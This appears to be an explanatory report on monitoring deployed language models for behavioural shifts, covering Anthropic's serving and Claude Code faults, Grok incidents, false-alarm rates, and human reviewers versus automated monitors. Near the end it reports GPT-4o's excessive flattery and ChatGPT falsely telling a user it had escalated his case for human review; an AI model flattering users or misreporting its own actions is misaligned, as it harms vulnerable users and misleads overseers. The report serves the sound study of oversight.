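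The most effective detector for this fault would have counted the ordinary requests reaching the million-token feature's servers, without examining any answers. The feature was still unreleased on August 5, so hardly any ordinary requests should have reached those servers. The count would have jumped from almost nothing to 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic. Scoring answers separately for each group of servers could also have worked.

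Customers who used Claude through other companies had little chance of finding the fault with probes. On Google's cloud platform, it affected fewer than 4 requests in a million, so an auditor who sent 10,000 probes there would have had at most a 4% chance of seeing it.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. A short program can count these characters, but the monitor would have to leave out translations and conversations in which the user writes Thai or Chinese. The normal rate should then be very low. Anthropic hasn't published the share of answers affected, but if it was as low as 0.8%, a few hundred answers might have been enough to detect the fault, which lasted eight days on Sonnet 4.

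The character corruption ended much sooner on the larger model, Opus 4.1. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a notice in which Anthropic blamed an upgrade to its serving software for 56.5 hours of degraded answers, from August 25 to 28. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), an entry from an outage-tracking service, dates the notice to August 29. The dates of the degraded answers match those of the corrupted characters, so this was probably the same fault. Anthropic reversed the upgrade before it told the public, but it hasn't disclosed what alerted its engineers. A monitor may have detected the fault first.

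The third fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable next token. A workaround had hidden the underlying compiler error since December 2024, but Anthropic removed the workaround in August, believing it was no longer needed. The effect depended on irrelevant details, such as which calculations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A single successful probe therefore proved very little. A better check would have recorded, inside the sampling step, how often the most probable token was missing from the list of candidates, which should never happen.

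InfoQ quotes a more basic criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests. These automatic checks run one piece of code on known inputs. They take fewer resources than statistical monitoring and can catch a bug before release, but this bug behaved so erratically that a unit test could have missed it by chance.

Anthropic ran regular evaluations and released changes to a small group first. Neither revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a line of broken code and then fixes it, the finished program passes its test, even though the user saw the error. Limits on engineers' access to conversations also slowed the investigation.

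Anthropic said users' reports helped it isolate the routing error and the dropped token. In a statement to The Decoder (*Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, 2025), it also said user feedback had helped it decide what to investigate first. As remedies, it announced more sensitive evaluations, a check for unexpected characters before each release, and evaluations that run continuously on the systems that serve customers. The continuous evaluations could have exposed the routing error if they sent enough requests to hit a fault affecting 0.8% of them.

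### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, complaints about Claude Code started to accumulate. Anthropic eventually traced the problem, this time, to three changes in the product rather than a server fault. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced what users described.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was only slightly less capable at medium effort and much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

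A monitor of reasoning length would have raised an alarm within minutes, but only about a change Anthropic had just made on purpose. Anthropic did not yet know whether users would accept the trade-off. Users' settings misleadingly suggested that they would, because most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the alternative easier to find. Direct feedback finally persuaded the company to restore the old default on April 7.

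The second change, on March 26, introduced the bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour, when Anthropic had meant to discard it only once. A monitor could easily have counted the earlier reasoning passages sent to the model on each turn. In a healthy session, that number grows with each turn after the break, but with the bug it stayed at one. A few returning users would have been enough to show the difference, but only if the monitor looked at them separately.

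The constant deletions also raised costs. Anthropic stores the processed beginning of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process it again, and the deletions made these stored copies useless. The company believes this is why some users reported reaching their usage limits unusually fast. Reuse of the stored text would have fallen after idle periods, and engineers already monitor this kind of number for financial reasons.

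The bug was hard for Anthropic's staff to notice. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when they tested the public version. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an April 16 instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Monitoring answer length would again not have revealed the problem, since the instruction was meant to shorten answers. The instruction harmed code quality, but several weeks of internal testing had found nothing, and the 3% drop was discovered only during the investigation.

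A drop of that size is hard to detect. If it means three percentage points and the model normally solves 60% of the tasks, a standard comparison needs about 4,200 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of finding it. Live traffic includes far more tasks, but there is rarely a reliable way to tell whether the code was good. Detection was also harder because Anthropic introduced the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, which had no earlier live traffic to compare against. The older Opus 4.6 also received the instruction, so comparing its results before and after April 16 would have been cleaner.

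This is the only change in the table that an automatic test is known to have identified before users did. Anthropic reversed it after four days. However, the test ran because people had been complaining for weeks about other faults.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It will now gradually release changes that might make the model less capable, which limits the harm and allows a concurrent comparison between users with and without the change. Anthropic also improved its automatic code review after an experiment in which Opus 4.7, given enough of the surrounding code, found the March 26 bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

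Anthropic and xAI each protected themselves mainly against their previous incident. The continuous evaluations Anthropic promised in September 2025 were designed for its servers, and the next faults appeared one layer above them. xAI tightened its control over the prompt, then received bad instructions through other code.

### Errors are found much faster

Providers react much faster when requests fail outright. On September 4, 2025, while Anthropic was still dealing with the three bugs, Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 14:30 UTC. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025), the company acknowledged the problem 21 minutes later, and the error rate was back to normal by 15:15. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) documents a similar incident the following January, in which engineers identified the cause 27 minutes after opening the report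 and resolved the problem 41 minutes after that.

The routing error took about four weeks to appear on the same status page. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a failed request returns an error code and affects everyone who gets one in the same way. But it does show that the company had the staff and procedures to respond within minutes once it had a clear number to act on.

The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* lists several more disruptions in August 2026. For the latest one, the public record shows a higher error rate but no sign of changed behaviour. The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 came from training and evaluation, so they don't show how well monitors work on live traffic.

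Monitoring may have detected a few problems before users did. In July 2025, shortly after the antisemitic posts, xAI announced that it had "spotted" two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes, and when asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk thought. Willison quotes the announcement, which doesn't explain how xAI found the faults. A clearer example, from outside the large providers, is the alarm that Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised about Parasail's change of hardware. Nobody is known to have complained about that change, though, so it may not have mattered to users.

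### Successes that nobody publishes

Companies usually publish an account of a fault because many people have already noticed it, so these accounts make monitors look worse than they are.

Selective publication can greatly distort the public record. Suppose that monitors catch 90 of every 100 behavioural shifts before users do, and that companies publish 2% of these cases but half of the other ten. The public record will then contain about two successes for every five failures, and a reader would conclude that monitors usually fail, although they caught 90% of the shifts first. These percentages are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

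Companies have some reason to advertise a monitor that works, especially after an embarrassing failure. Anthropic, for example, published the spam operation that Clio had uncovered. The shortage of similar stories about behavioural shifts is therefore weak evidence that monitors rarely catch them. The evidence would be stronger if the companies hadn't described what they lacked at the time, such as a test for flattery at OpenAI or continuous evaluations of live systems at Anthropic. These admissions explain particular misses better than the number of incidents does.

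The record also makes users look more reliable than they are, because it includes the complaints that turned out to be right and omits most of those that didn't. In August 2024, many people thought that Claude had become less helpful. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's reply that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that the company had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it. When Anthropic did confirm a fault a year later, Willison considered the news notable because such complaints often prove unfounded. So in early August 2025, Anthropic had some reason to treat the first reports as noise.

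The detectors proposed above also benefit from hindsight. Only the broad word count, the separate scores for each group of servers and the toxicity score are ones that somebody might plausibly have set up without knowing the fault.

The nine changes are also fewer than nine independent cases, because they come from three companies and six of them come from two investigations at Anthropic.

Internal records are less affected by this selection, because engineers log incidents whether or not the public hears about them. Monitors do better in the Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied than in the public cases, but most of those incidents were failed deployments and slow or unavailable services. When the model returned bad answers, users often had to report it. Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of reports by people partly to monitors adapted from other cloud services, and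 partly to 45.9% of the AI services still being in development or preview. They also note that Microsoft's automatic tools resolve some problems before customers are affected, so even its internal records may leave out some of the successes.

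## False alarms in practice

An early alarm about a behavioural shift helps only if somebody acts on it. When most alarms are false, engineers start to ignore or silence them and may miss a real shift.

### A small error rate adds up

Suppose the pharmacy checks 50 metrics every hour, such as answer length and the refusal rate for each kind of question. That makes 1,200 tests a day. If each test has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the staff will get 1.2 false alarms a day on average, or about 438 a year. Each metric on its own gives a false alarm only about once every six weeks (an average run length of 1,000 hours).

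Now suppose that six real shifts occur during the year and the monitor catches 90% of them, or 5.4 on average. The *precision* of the alerts, meaning the share that are real, is then

5.4 / (5.4 + 438) ≈ 1.2%.

If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, staff will spend 219 hours a year on false alarms, or about 41 hours for every real shift they find. A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, since catching all six shifts would raise precision only to 1.4%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 81,000 tests.

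### Engineers who ignore alerts

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning systems for uses ranging from advertising to self-driving cars. The interviews predate ChatGPT, and most of the models made predictions rather than writing text. Among problems with data, the engineers complained most often about false alarms. Many had put an alert on every column of a model's input and output data, so even a low error rate produced a constant stream of alerts.

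One engineer said that "you typically ignore most alerts" and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer could remember only one alert in years that had been worth getting up for at night. Another described how new colleagues dreaded their first week or two on call because they didn't yet know which alerts to take seriously. To reduce the noise, that company had built a tool that tracked how often staff had ignored each alert. None of the 18 engineers had found settings that caught real problems without too many false alarms.

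Late feedback made it harder to tell whether an alert was justified. An engineer in finance had to wait at least two weeks to learn whether the model's predictions had been right.

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. In five of the seven group discussions, participants said they could easily detect that data had shifted but struggled to tell a technical fault from a harmless change, such as a seasonal one. They usually had to ask analysts or other experts to explain the shift. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", because colleagues reported strange outputs when they saw them.

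These discussions, too, were mostly about predictive models. For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* argues that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live output beyond error rates and response times. Many may not yet receive enough quality alerts to develop alert fatigue.

### How many alarms are false

Chen and colleagues report that 11.0% of the incidents raised by monitors in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other cloud services. This "false alarm rate" is the share of alarms that were false, whereas the 0.001 in the pharmacy example is the chance of a false alarm in a single test. The monitors for the AI services therefore had a precision of 89%, far above the pharmacy's 1.2%. But most of the incidents they raised weren't behavioural shifts, which are rarer and harder to recognise.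 Of the incidents that people reported in the AI services, 6.6% were false alarms.

Automatically generated rules for checking data can produce far more false alarms. *Auto-Validate* (2021) tested two tools that examine existing data and suggest rules for future data. On production data, Google's TFDV raised false alarms on more than 90% of the text columns, and Amazon's Deequ on more than 20%. Rules based on past values are often too narrow. For example, a rule that accepts only the dates in existing data will reject any new date. Engineers are supposed to review the suggested rules before using them, but the test skipped this step.

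Small samples are another source of false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data in which nothing had changed. One of the detectors was the *population stability index* (PSI), a measure popular in banking:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of the data in range i, such as ages 30 to 35. By convention, a PSI above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 records a day, this rule raised a false alarm on all 30 days. False alarms occurred on 12 days with 150 records a day, on fewer than two days with 200, and on none with 300.

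Much of this happens because the threshold is the same for every sample size. With ten ranges of equal size, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of records. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.2. A company would have the same problem if it applied the rule to a language in which it gets only 50 requests a day.

Singh also concludes that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduces false alarms. However, the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without it, so this simulation doesn't show how well the correction works.

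### Alerts at Instagram

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta tried several kinds of alert before finding one its engineers could use. Meta frequently retrains its prediction models on new data, so a bug that corrupts the data can also damage the next version of the model. At first, engineers got an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a data column fell by more than 30%. This produced so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts. Some engineers improved the precision by adjusting the threshold by hand, but this took so much work that they eventually gave up on the method.

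The replacement, called GATE, works in four steps:

1. It computes six summary statistics for each column every day, such as the average and the share of non-missing values.
2. It measures how far each statistic is from its average over the previous week.
3. It averages these deviations over groups of columns that usually move together.
4. It compares the result with the most similar earlier days on which the model worked well, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large.

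The grouping matters because one bug can affect hundreds of related columns, and because at least one of 20,000 columns almost always looks odd. It also helped with diagnosis. In one case, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a performance drop. The most unusual group consisted mostly of audio columns, which pointed to a bug involving sound.

The researchers tested GATE on about a month of data from each of two Instagram systems, using real drops in performance that an engineer had checked. They set each method's threshold so that it caught 90% of the drops. The best new method was on average 2.9 times as precise as an existing one on the first system and 1.3 times as precise on the second. The second system left less room for improvement because it had problems on 44 to 59% of days, depending on how a problem is defined. Even an alarm every day would have been right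 about half the time.

The test was small, with about five to ten bad days on the first system. To find the threshold that caught 90% of the drops, the researchers also needed to know when the drops had occurred, and an operator can't know that in advance.

### Real changes that do no harm

Some alerts are statistically correct but still waste time, because the change they report doesn't matter. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton studied this in *Failing Loudly* (2018), using image recognition models. They altered images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and tested whether various methods detected the changes. With 1,000 new images, their best method detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

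They also found shifts that nobody had created. A well-known collection of handwritten digits has two parts that are supposed to be random samples of the same material, but the sixes in one part lean slightly further to the right. The difference is hard to see and had no important effect on the model's accuracy, but the p-value was 0.00000000027.

To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. They obtained the correct labels for the images it most confidently classified as new, then checked how often the original model was right about them. If the original model made many mistakes, they considered the shift harmful. This method required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images.

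After an alarm, the pharmacy could similarly use a classifier to select the answers most typical of the new period, and a pharmacist would check perhaps 50 of them. If most were correct answers about a new flu medicine, the staff could close the alert. This would work less well for a wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer, because the classifier might not flag the answer as new, and the pharmacist would then never see it.

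### What the remedies cost

A *persistence rule* is one of the simplest ways to reduce false alarms. Suppose the pharmacy raises an alarm only when the same metric crosses its threshold in two consecutive hours. If chance fluctuations in different hours are independent, false alarms fall from 438 a year to about 0.4 (438 × 0.001).

Suppose also that each real shift lasts until somebody fixes it and has a 90% chance of crossing the threshold each hour. The monitor then catches 81% of shifts (0.9 × 0.9), or 4.9 out of six, in their first two hours. Precision rises from 1.2% to 92%, and the average detection delay grows from 1.1 hourly checks to 2.3.

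The delay is longer for subtle shifts. If a shift has a 30% chance of crossing the threshold in any hour, the average delay grows from about 3 hours to 14. A fault that lasts less than two hours may go undetected.

The gain in precision also depends heavily on false alarms being independent from one hour to the next. If a large customer submits an unusual batch of questions, the metric may stay high for several hours. Even if only a fifth of the false alarms continue into the next hour, 88 a year will remain, and precision will be just 5%.

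This is how other remedies would work with the same numbers:

| Rule for raising or reading an alert | False alarms a year | Real shifts caught at the first opportunity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any metric, any hour | 438 | 5.4 | 1.2% |
| Same metric in two consecutive hours, independent | 0.4 | 4.9 | 92% |
| Same metric in two consecutive hours, a fifth of false alarms continue | 88 | 4.9 | 5% |
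| Any two metrics in the same hour | 11 | 4.9, if every shift affects two metrics | 31% |
| Stricter threshold, to allow for 1,200 tests a day | 18 | 4.0 | 18% |
| Only within a day of one of 50 releases a year | 60 | 5.4, if every shift follows a release | 8% |

**Requiring two signals.** In a discussion held by Leest and colleagues, one participant said that combining signals gives "a much cleaner signal". The participant's team takes a shift seriously only if several measurements move together, such as the share of missing values in a column and the model's predictions. However, a fault that affects only one metric never raises an alarm. The corrupted characters in Claude's answers, for example, might not have changed answer length or refusals. The two signals must also be reasonably independent. Answer length and computing cost usually rise together, so their agreement adds little evidence.

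**Controlling false discoveries.** The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the daily chance at 5%, the pharmacy would use a threshold of 0.05/1,200, or about 0.00004, for each test. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is equally strict when only one metric has changed and less strict when many have.

Most days have no real shift, and applying either method to each day's tests still leaves a 5% chance of a false alarm on those days. That adds up to about 18 days with false alarms a year, compared with at most six real shifts, so far fewer than 95% of the year's alerts will be real. The stricter threshold also makes the monitor less sensitive. If the measurements are roughly normally distributed, its chance of catching a shift in the first test falls from 90% to 67%. Restoring it to 90% would take about 42% more answers per test,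 or 85 minutes of traffic instead of an hour.

**Seasonal baselines.** GATE compares each day with individual earlier days, both weekdays and weekends, rather than with an overall average. This prevents many false alarms about ordinary weekly patterns, but it requires enough history, and GATE's alerts seemed almost random in its first week. Holidays are even harder to handle because they come only once a year. A baseline that keeps moving can also hide a gradual shift.

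**Ranking by severity.** The engineers interviewed in 2022 often had more bugs in their queue than they could handle, so they prioritized them. If a ranking placed all the pharmacy's real alerts in the top tenth, the staff could read 44 alerts a year instead of 443. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a related method used by security teams, in which software adds up the risk from suspicious events for each user or machine and alerts analysts only when the total crosses a threshold. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as severe. For example, a ranking based on user ratings would probably have put GPT-4o's flattery near the bottom.

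**Linking alerts to releases.** An alert soon after a release is more likely to be real, and the release suggests where to look for the cause. Leest and colleagues found that companies record these changes but may not link them to alerts automatically. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a changed setting. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, groups performance alerts from the same software version. According to *A Dataset of Performance Measurements and Alerts from Mozilla (Data Artifact)* (2025), its staff then check each group and record whether the problem was real.

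If the pharmacy looked only at alerts that followed its own releases, it would miss changes that its model provider made without notice. If three of the six shifts came from the provider, precision would fall from 8% to about 4%. The rule is of little use to a company that releases changes every day, because every alert would follow a release.

### Real incidents, injected faults and vendors' claims

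Few monitoring methods have been tested in live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that presented a method or tool. Only nine reported an evaluation in live production, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. Almost all of those 45 came from outside the academic literature, mainly from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. The evidence was especially limited for generative AI, where vendors' claims dominated.

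Meta's results are unusual because they measure detection of real failures. Microsoft's figures also come from real incidents, but they don't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many faults escaped both monitors and people. The false-alarm rates for TFDV and Deequ come from real data but don't measure how many faults the tools would catch.

Rabanser and colleagues and Singh created the changes that their detectors had to find, as did most researchers who tested detectors on language models, including Richter and colleagues and Dima and colleagues. Researchers who inject a fault know exactly when it began, so they can measure detection delays and missed faults. But they also choose its size, and a detector that catches 90% of large injected faults may catch far fewer of the faults that occur in practice. No independent researcher seems to have published a detection rate for real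 behavioural shifts in language models.

Vendors are more confident. Wells writes in *9 Best LLM Output Drift Monitoring Platforms* that automated monitoring can cut the time to detection from days to minutes. Wells works in marketing at Galileo, whose product comes first in the list, and gives no false-alarm rate for any of the nine products. Naveed and colleagues cite the monitoring company Sentry's own claims that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product and that incidents are resolved 20 to 30% faster.

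The tianpan.co blog post *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* gives precise figures without connecting them to any particular study. It states that a certain change in answer length corresponds to a drop in quality 87% of the time and appears about 11 days before users complain. It also states that teams that combine several signals reach an AUC of about 0.93.

Even if the last figure were correct, the monitor might not be useful. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 would catch only about 16% of shifts in a single test at the pharmacy's false-alarm rate of 0.001.

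## Human reviewers and users compared with automated monitors

After Grok's unprompted replies about South Africa in May 2025, xAI promised a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. People can notice faults that nobody has programmed a monitor to find, but even a large team can read only a tiny part of a busy service's output. Users together see nearly all of it, but few report problems, and some enjoy answers that are bad for them.

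### What is known about xAI's team

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported xAI's promise of a monitoring team. xAI doesn't seem to have disclosed how many people joined the team, how they choose what to read, or whether they have ever caught a fault.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock requires at least five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI had dozens. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. If xAI kept its promise, other staff must have done most of the watching.

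They may have been the company's safety operations analysts. xAI's job advert *Manager, Safety Operations* describes a group in Bastrop, Texas, that acts on content and behaviour that break the terms of service and labels examples to improve Grok. The manager works either Tuesday to Saturday or Sunday to Thursday, so two managers could cover the whole week. The advert doesn't mention night shifts or comparing Grok's answers with earlier ones. A later advert from SpaceXAI, as the company then called itself, gives a senior analyst much the same work.

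Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 would have been an obvious test of the team, but xAI hasn't said whether the team was operating by then. Staff noticed the posts in the morning, and xAI switched Grok off at about 3 p.m. Faster detection wouldn't have shortened that delay of at least three hours. xAI's precautions as a whole, whatever they were, let hateful posts continue for hours.

Anyone on duty also had reason to expect unusual answers, because Elon Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok on July 4 and told users they would "notice a difference" when they asked it questions (Maginative). When xAI found faults in Grok 4 later that month, it said it was "actively monitoring" the model (Fortune, 2025) but did not say whether people or software did this.

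### What 20 reviewers would see

An invented example shows what such a team could achieve. Suppose 20 reviewers each read 60 randomly chosen answers an hour, or 1,200 in total, and a fault affects 0.1% of answers. The chance that they meet at least one affected answer in an hour is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

On average they meet 1.2 an hour, so it takes a little over four hours before they can expect to have seen five. For a 90% chance of having seen five, they need nearly seven hours. The affected share matters a great deal:

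| Affected share | Affected answers an hour, at 100 million answers a day | Affected answers the reviewers meet in an hour | Chance of meeting at least one in an hour | Time until they can expect five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42,000 | 12 | Almost 100% | 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 4,200 | 1.2 | 70% | 4.2 hours |
| 0.01% | 420 | 0.12 | 11% | 42 hours |

The time reviewers take to notice a problem doesn't depend on how many answers the service produces. A team of 20 is as quick at a company with a million answers a day as at one with 100 million, but the larger service sends out 100 times as many bad answers before the team notices.

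Reviewers may also see affected answers without recognising a shift. If five affected answers reach the 20 reviewers at random, there is a 58% chance that no reviewer gets more than one. Each person may then dismiss a single odd answer as bad luck, so the team needs a shared log of odd answers. It also needs to know how often such answers normally turn up. If 0.05% of answers already had a similar problem and the fault raised that to 0.15%, the team would see 1.8 an hour instead of 0.6. A CUSUM of these sightings, set to give one false alarm per 1,000 hours, would take about nine hours to detect the rise.

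A word counter checks every answer. Suppose a particular word normally appears in 0.01% of answers, and the fault adds it to another 0.1%. The counter needs about 12,600 answers to detect the fault, according to the formula for detection delay, if it is set to allow one false alarm per billion answers. A service with 100 million answers a day produces that many in 11 seconds, while the reviewers would take more than ten hours to read them.

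A human reviewer does better than the counter if a fault produces nothing the counter is set to detect, such as when a service sends customers replies meant for somebody else. A reviewer who sees the question and the reply together would probably spot the first misdirected reply, which would come after about 50 minutes on average if 0.1% of replies were affected.

Both people and automated monitors would miss some faults. A reviewer at the pharmacy who has a minute for each answer is unlikely to check whether a plausible dose is correct, unless the reviewer is a pharmacist.

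### Attention, accuracy and cost

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every affected answer they read, but research on sustained attention suggests they will miss some. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reporting occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

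People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people searched for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the 20 reviewers also missed 30% of affected answers, their chance of noticing one within an hour would fall from 70% to 57%, and they would take about six hours on average to notice five.

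How well these results apply to reading model output is uncertain. Reviewers are much less likely to overlook an answer that praises Hitler than a double step on a dial, but more likely to overlook an answer that is slightly too confident. A company can measure the miss rate by mixing known bad answers into what the team reads. This also means reviewers see bad answers more often.

Direct comparisons of human moderators with language models usually measure how well each applies a written rule to single items, rather than how well each detects anomalies. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi et al., 2025), professional reviewers and several models judged whether videos were suitable for advertisers. The reviewers were more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.91 for the best model, but they cost more than ten times as much. The models are now old, so the difference in accuracy has probably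 shrunk.

A stable standard matters more for detecting a shift than a constant error rate, and a team of people doesn't automatically share a stable standard. If the day staff flag 1% of ordinary answers and the night staff flag 1.5%, the share of flagged answers will rise by half every evening even if the model hasn't changed. New employees and revised guidelines have the same effect. Li proposed checking AI judges with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers rescored at regular intervals. This would work for people too, if they don't remember the answers.

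The cost difference is larger for text. To keep 20 reviewers on duty at all times, the company would have to employ at least 84. If each reviewer costs $30 an hour, the 20 on duty would cost $14,400 a day and read 28,800 answers, at 50 cents each. At Clio's 2024 price of about $0.0005 per conversation, the same money would pay for automatic summaries of nearly 29 million conversations a day.

### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

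OpenAI already pays people to read conversations on a large scale, though mostly to improve its models rather than to detect anomalies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and to rate and criticise the answers. Internal documents show the contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

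Ratings like these could serve as a monitor. If contractors scored a random sample of outputs by the same instructions every day, OpenAI could chart the scores for each model version and test them for a change point. Nothing published shows that it does this.

Other reviewers look for dangerous conversations. OpenAI (2025) describes combining human review with classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. When its systems detect a user who is planning to harm other people, OpenAI passes the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the few people who search through millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep pace with the disturbing material in them.

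An overloaded review team is poor at detecting shifts. For example, a team might be able to read only 500 of the 5,000 conversations that software flags each day. If a model update doubles the flags to 10,000, the team still reads 500, and if it picks them at random, they will look much like the previous day's. Software can detect the change by counting the conversations in the queue, but reviewers will see hardly any sign of it in the ones they read.

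Like word counters, reviewers mostly find what they are told to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that early in 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

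After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A monitor that tracked this rate continuously, with an accurate classifier and one false alarm per billion users checked, would detect a doubling to 0.14% after checking about 76,000 users. But the rate measures the condition of the users, which can change for reasons unrelated to the model, so OpenAI would also have to examine how ChatGPT answered them.

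### A million words with one user

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. The delusion lasted nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later read the whole exchange of more than a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

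Adler ran his analysis months afterwards, so it shows that the tools could detect the problem, but not that OpenAI was applying them to Brooks's conversation at the time or that an employee saw an alert and ignored it. Either way, nobody stepped in while the conversation was going on.

Brooks tried to report it. He first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know, and ChatGPT replied that it had raised the matter internally and marked it for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do either. Brooks then wrote to the support team, described severe psychological harm and offered full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. When he protested, he got a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes and advice to click thumbs-down on bad answers. A third attempt was also unsuccessful.

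Brooks needed someone to interrupt one harmful conversation, and a single strong flag is enough reason to do that. Detecting a behavioural shift is a separate problem that takes many conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. The service had about 800 million weekly users at the time, or 16 million for each known case. A team that reads random answers would hardly ever see one of these cases, and a monitor that tracks averages wouldn't detect them. Conversely, a shift can affect every user slightly without producing any conversation that a safety team would stop.

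If OpenAI had counted how often its tools flagged each version of ChatGPT for agreeing too readily, the flags that should have prompted help for Brooks could also have revealed a change in the model.

### Users as the third detector

Users see far more output than any team of reviewers. Cox puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people, who read answers to questions they care about. Users can also know things that reviewers don't. Sheahan describes a user who had just felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently named a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. A reviewer who didn't know where the user was might have found the answer convincing.

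User reports are harder to use than their number suggests. One of the first signs that ChatGPT had changed came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from users. The users were delighted to have found a chatbot that they felt understood them better than any person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, about a month before the April update that made ChatGPT more flattering. A monitor that tracked complaints would have classified these emails as praise, if it had counted them at all.

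In the trial before OpenAI launched its April update, users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But when OpenAI released it to everyone, the most vocal users objected immediately. The trial measured which replies an average user liked, while the complaints came from people who had noticed a pattern and disliked it enough to write about it.

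Users stopped complaining while the model was still too flattering. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too flattering, and GG was one of them. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* identifies the model that misled Brooks in May as GPT-4o, the model that received these updates. An automatic comparison of May's answers with those from early April would have shown little change, because the April answers were already too flattering. Users also had trouble noticing the flattery, since GG seemed normal after HH.

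### Counting complaints

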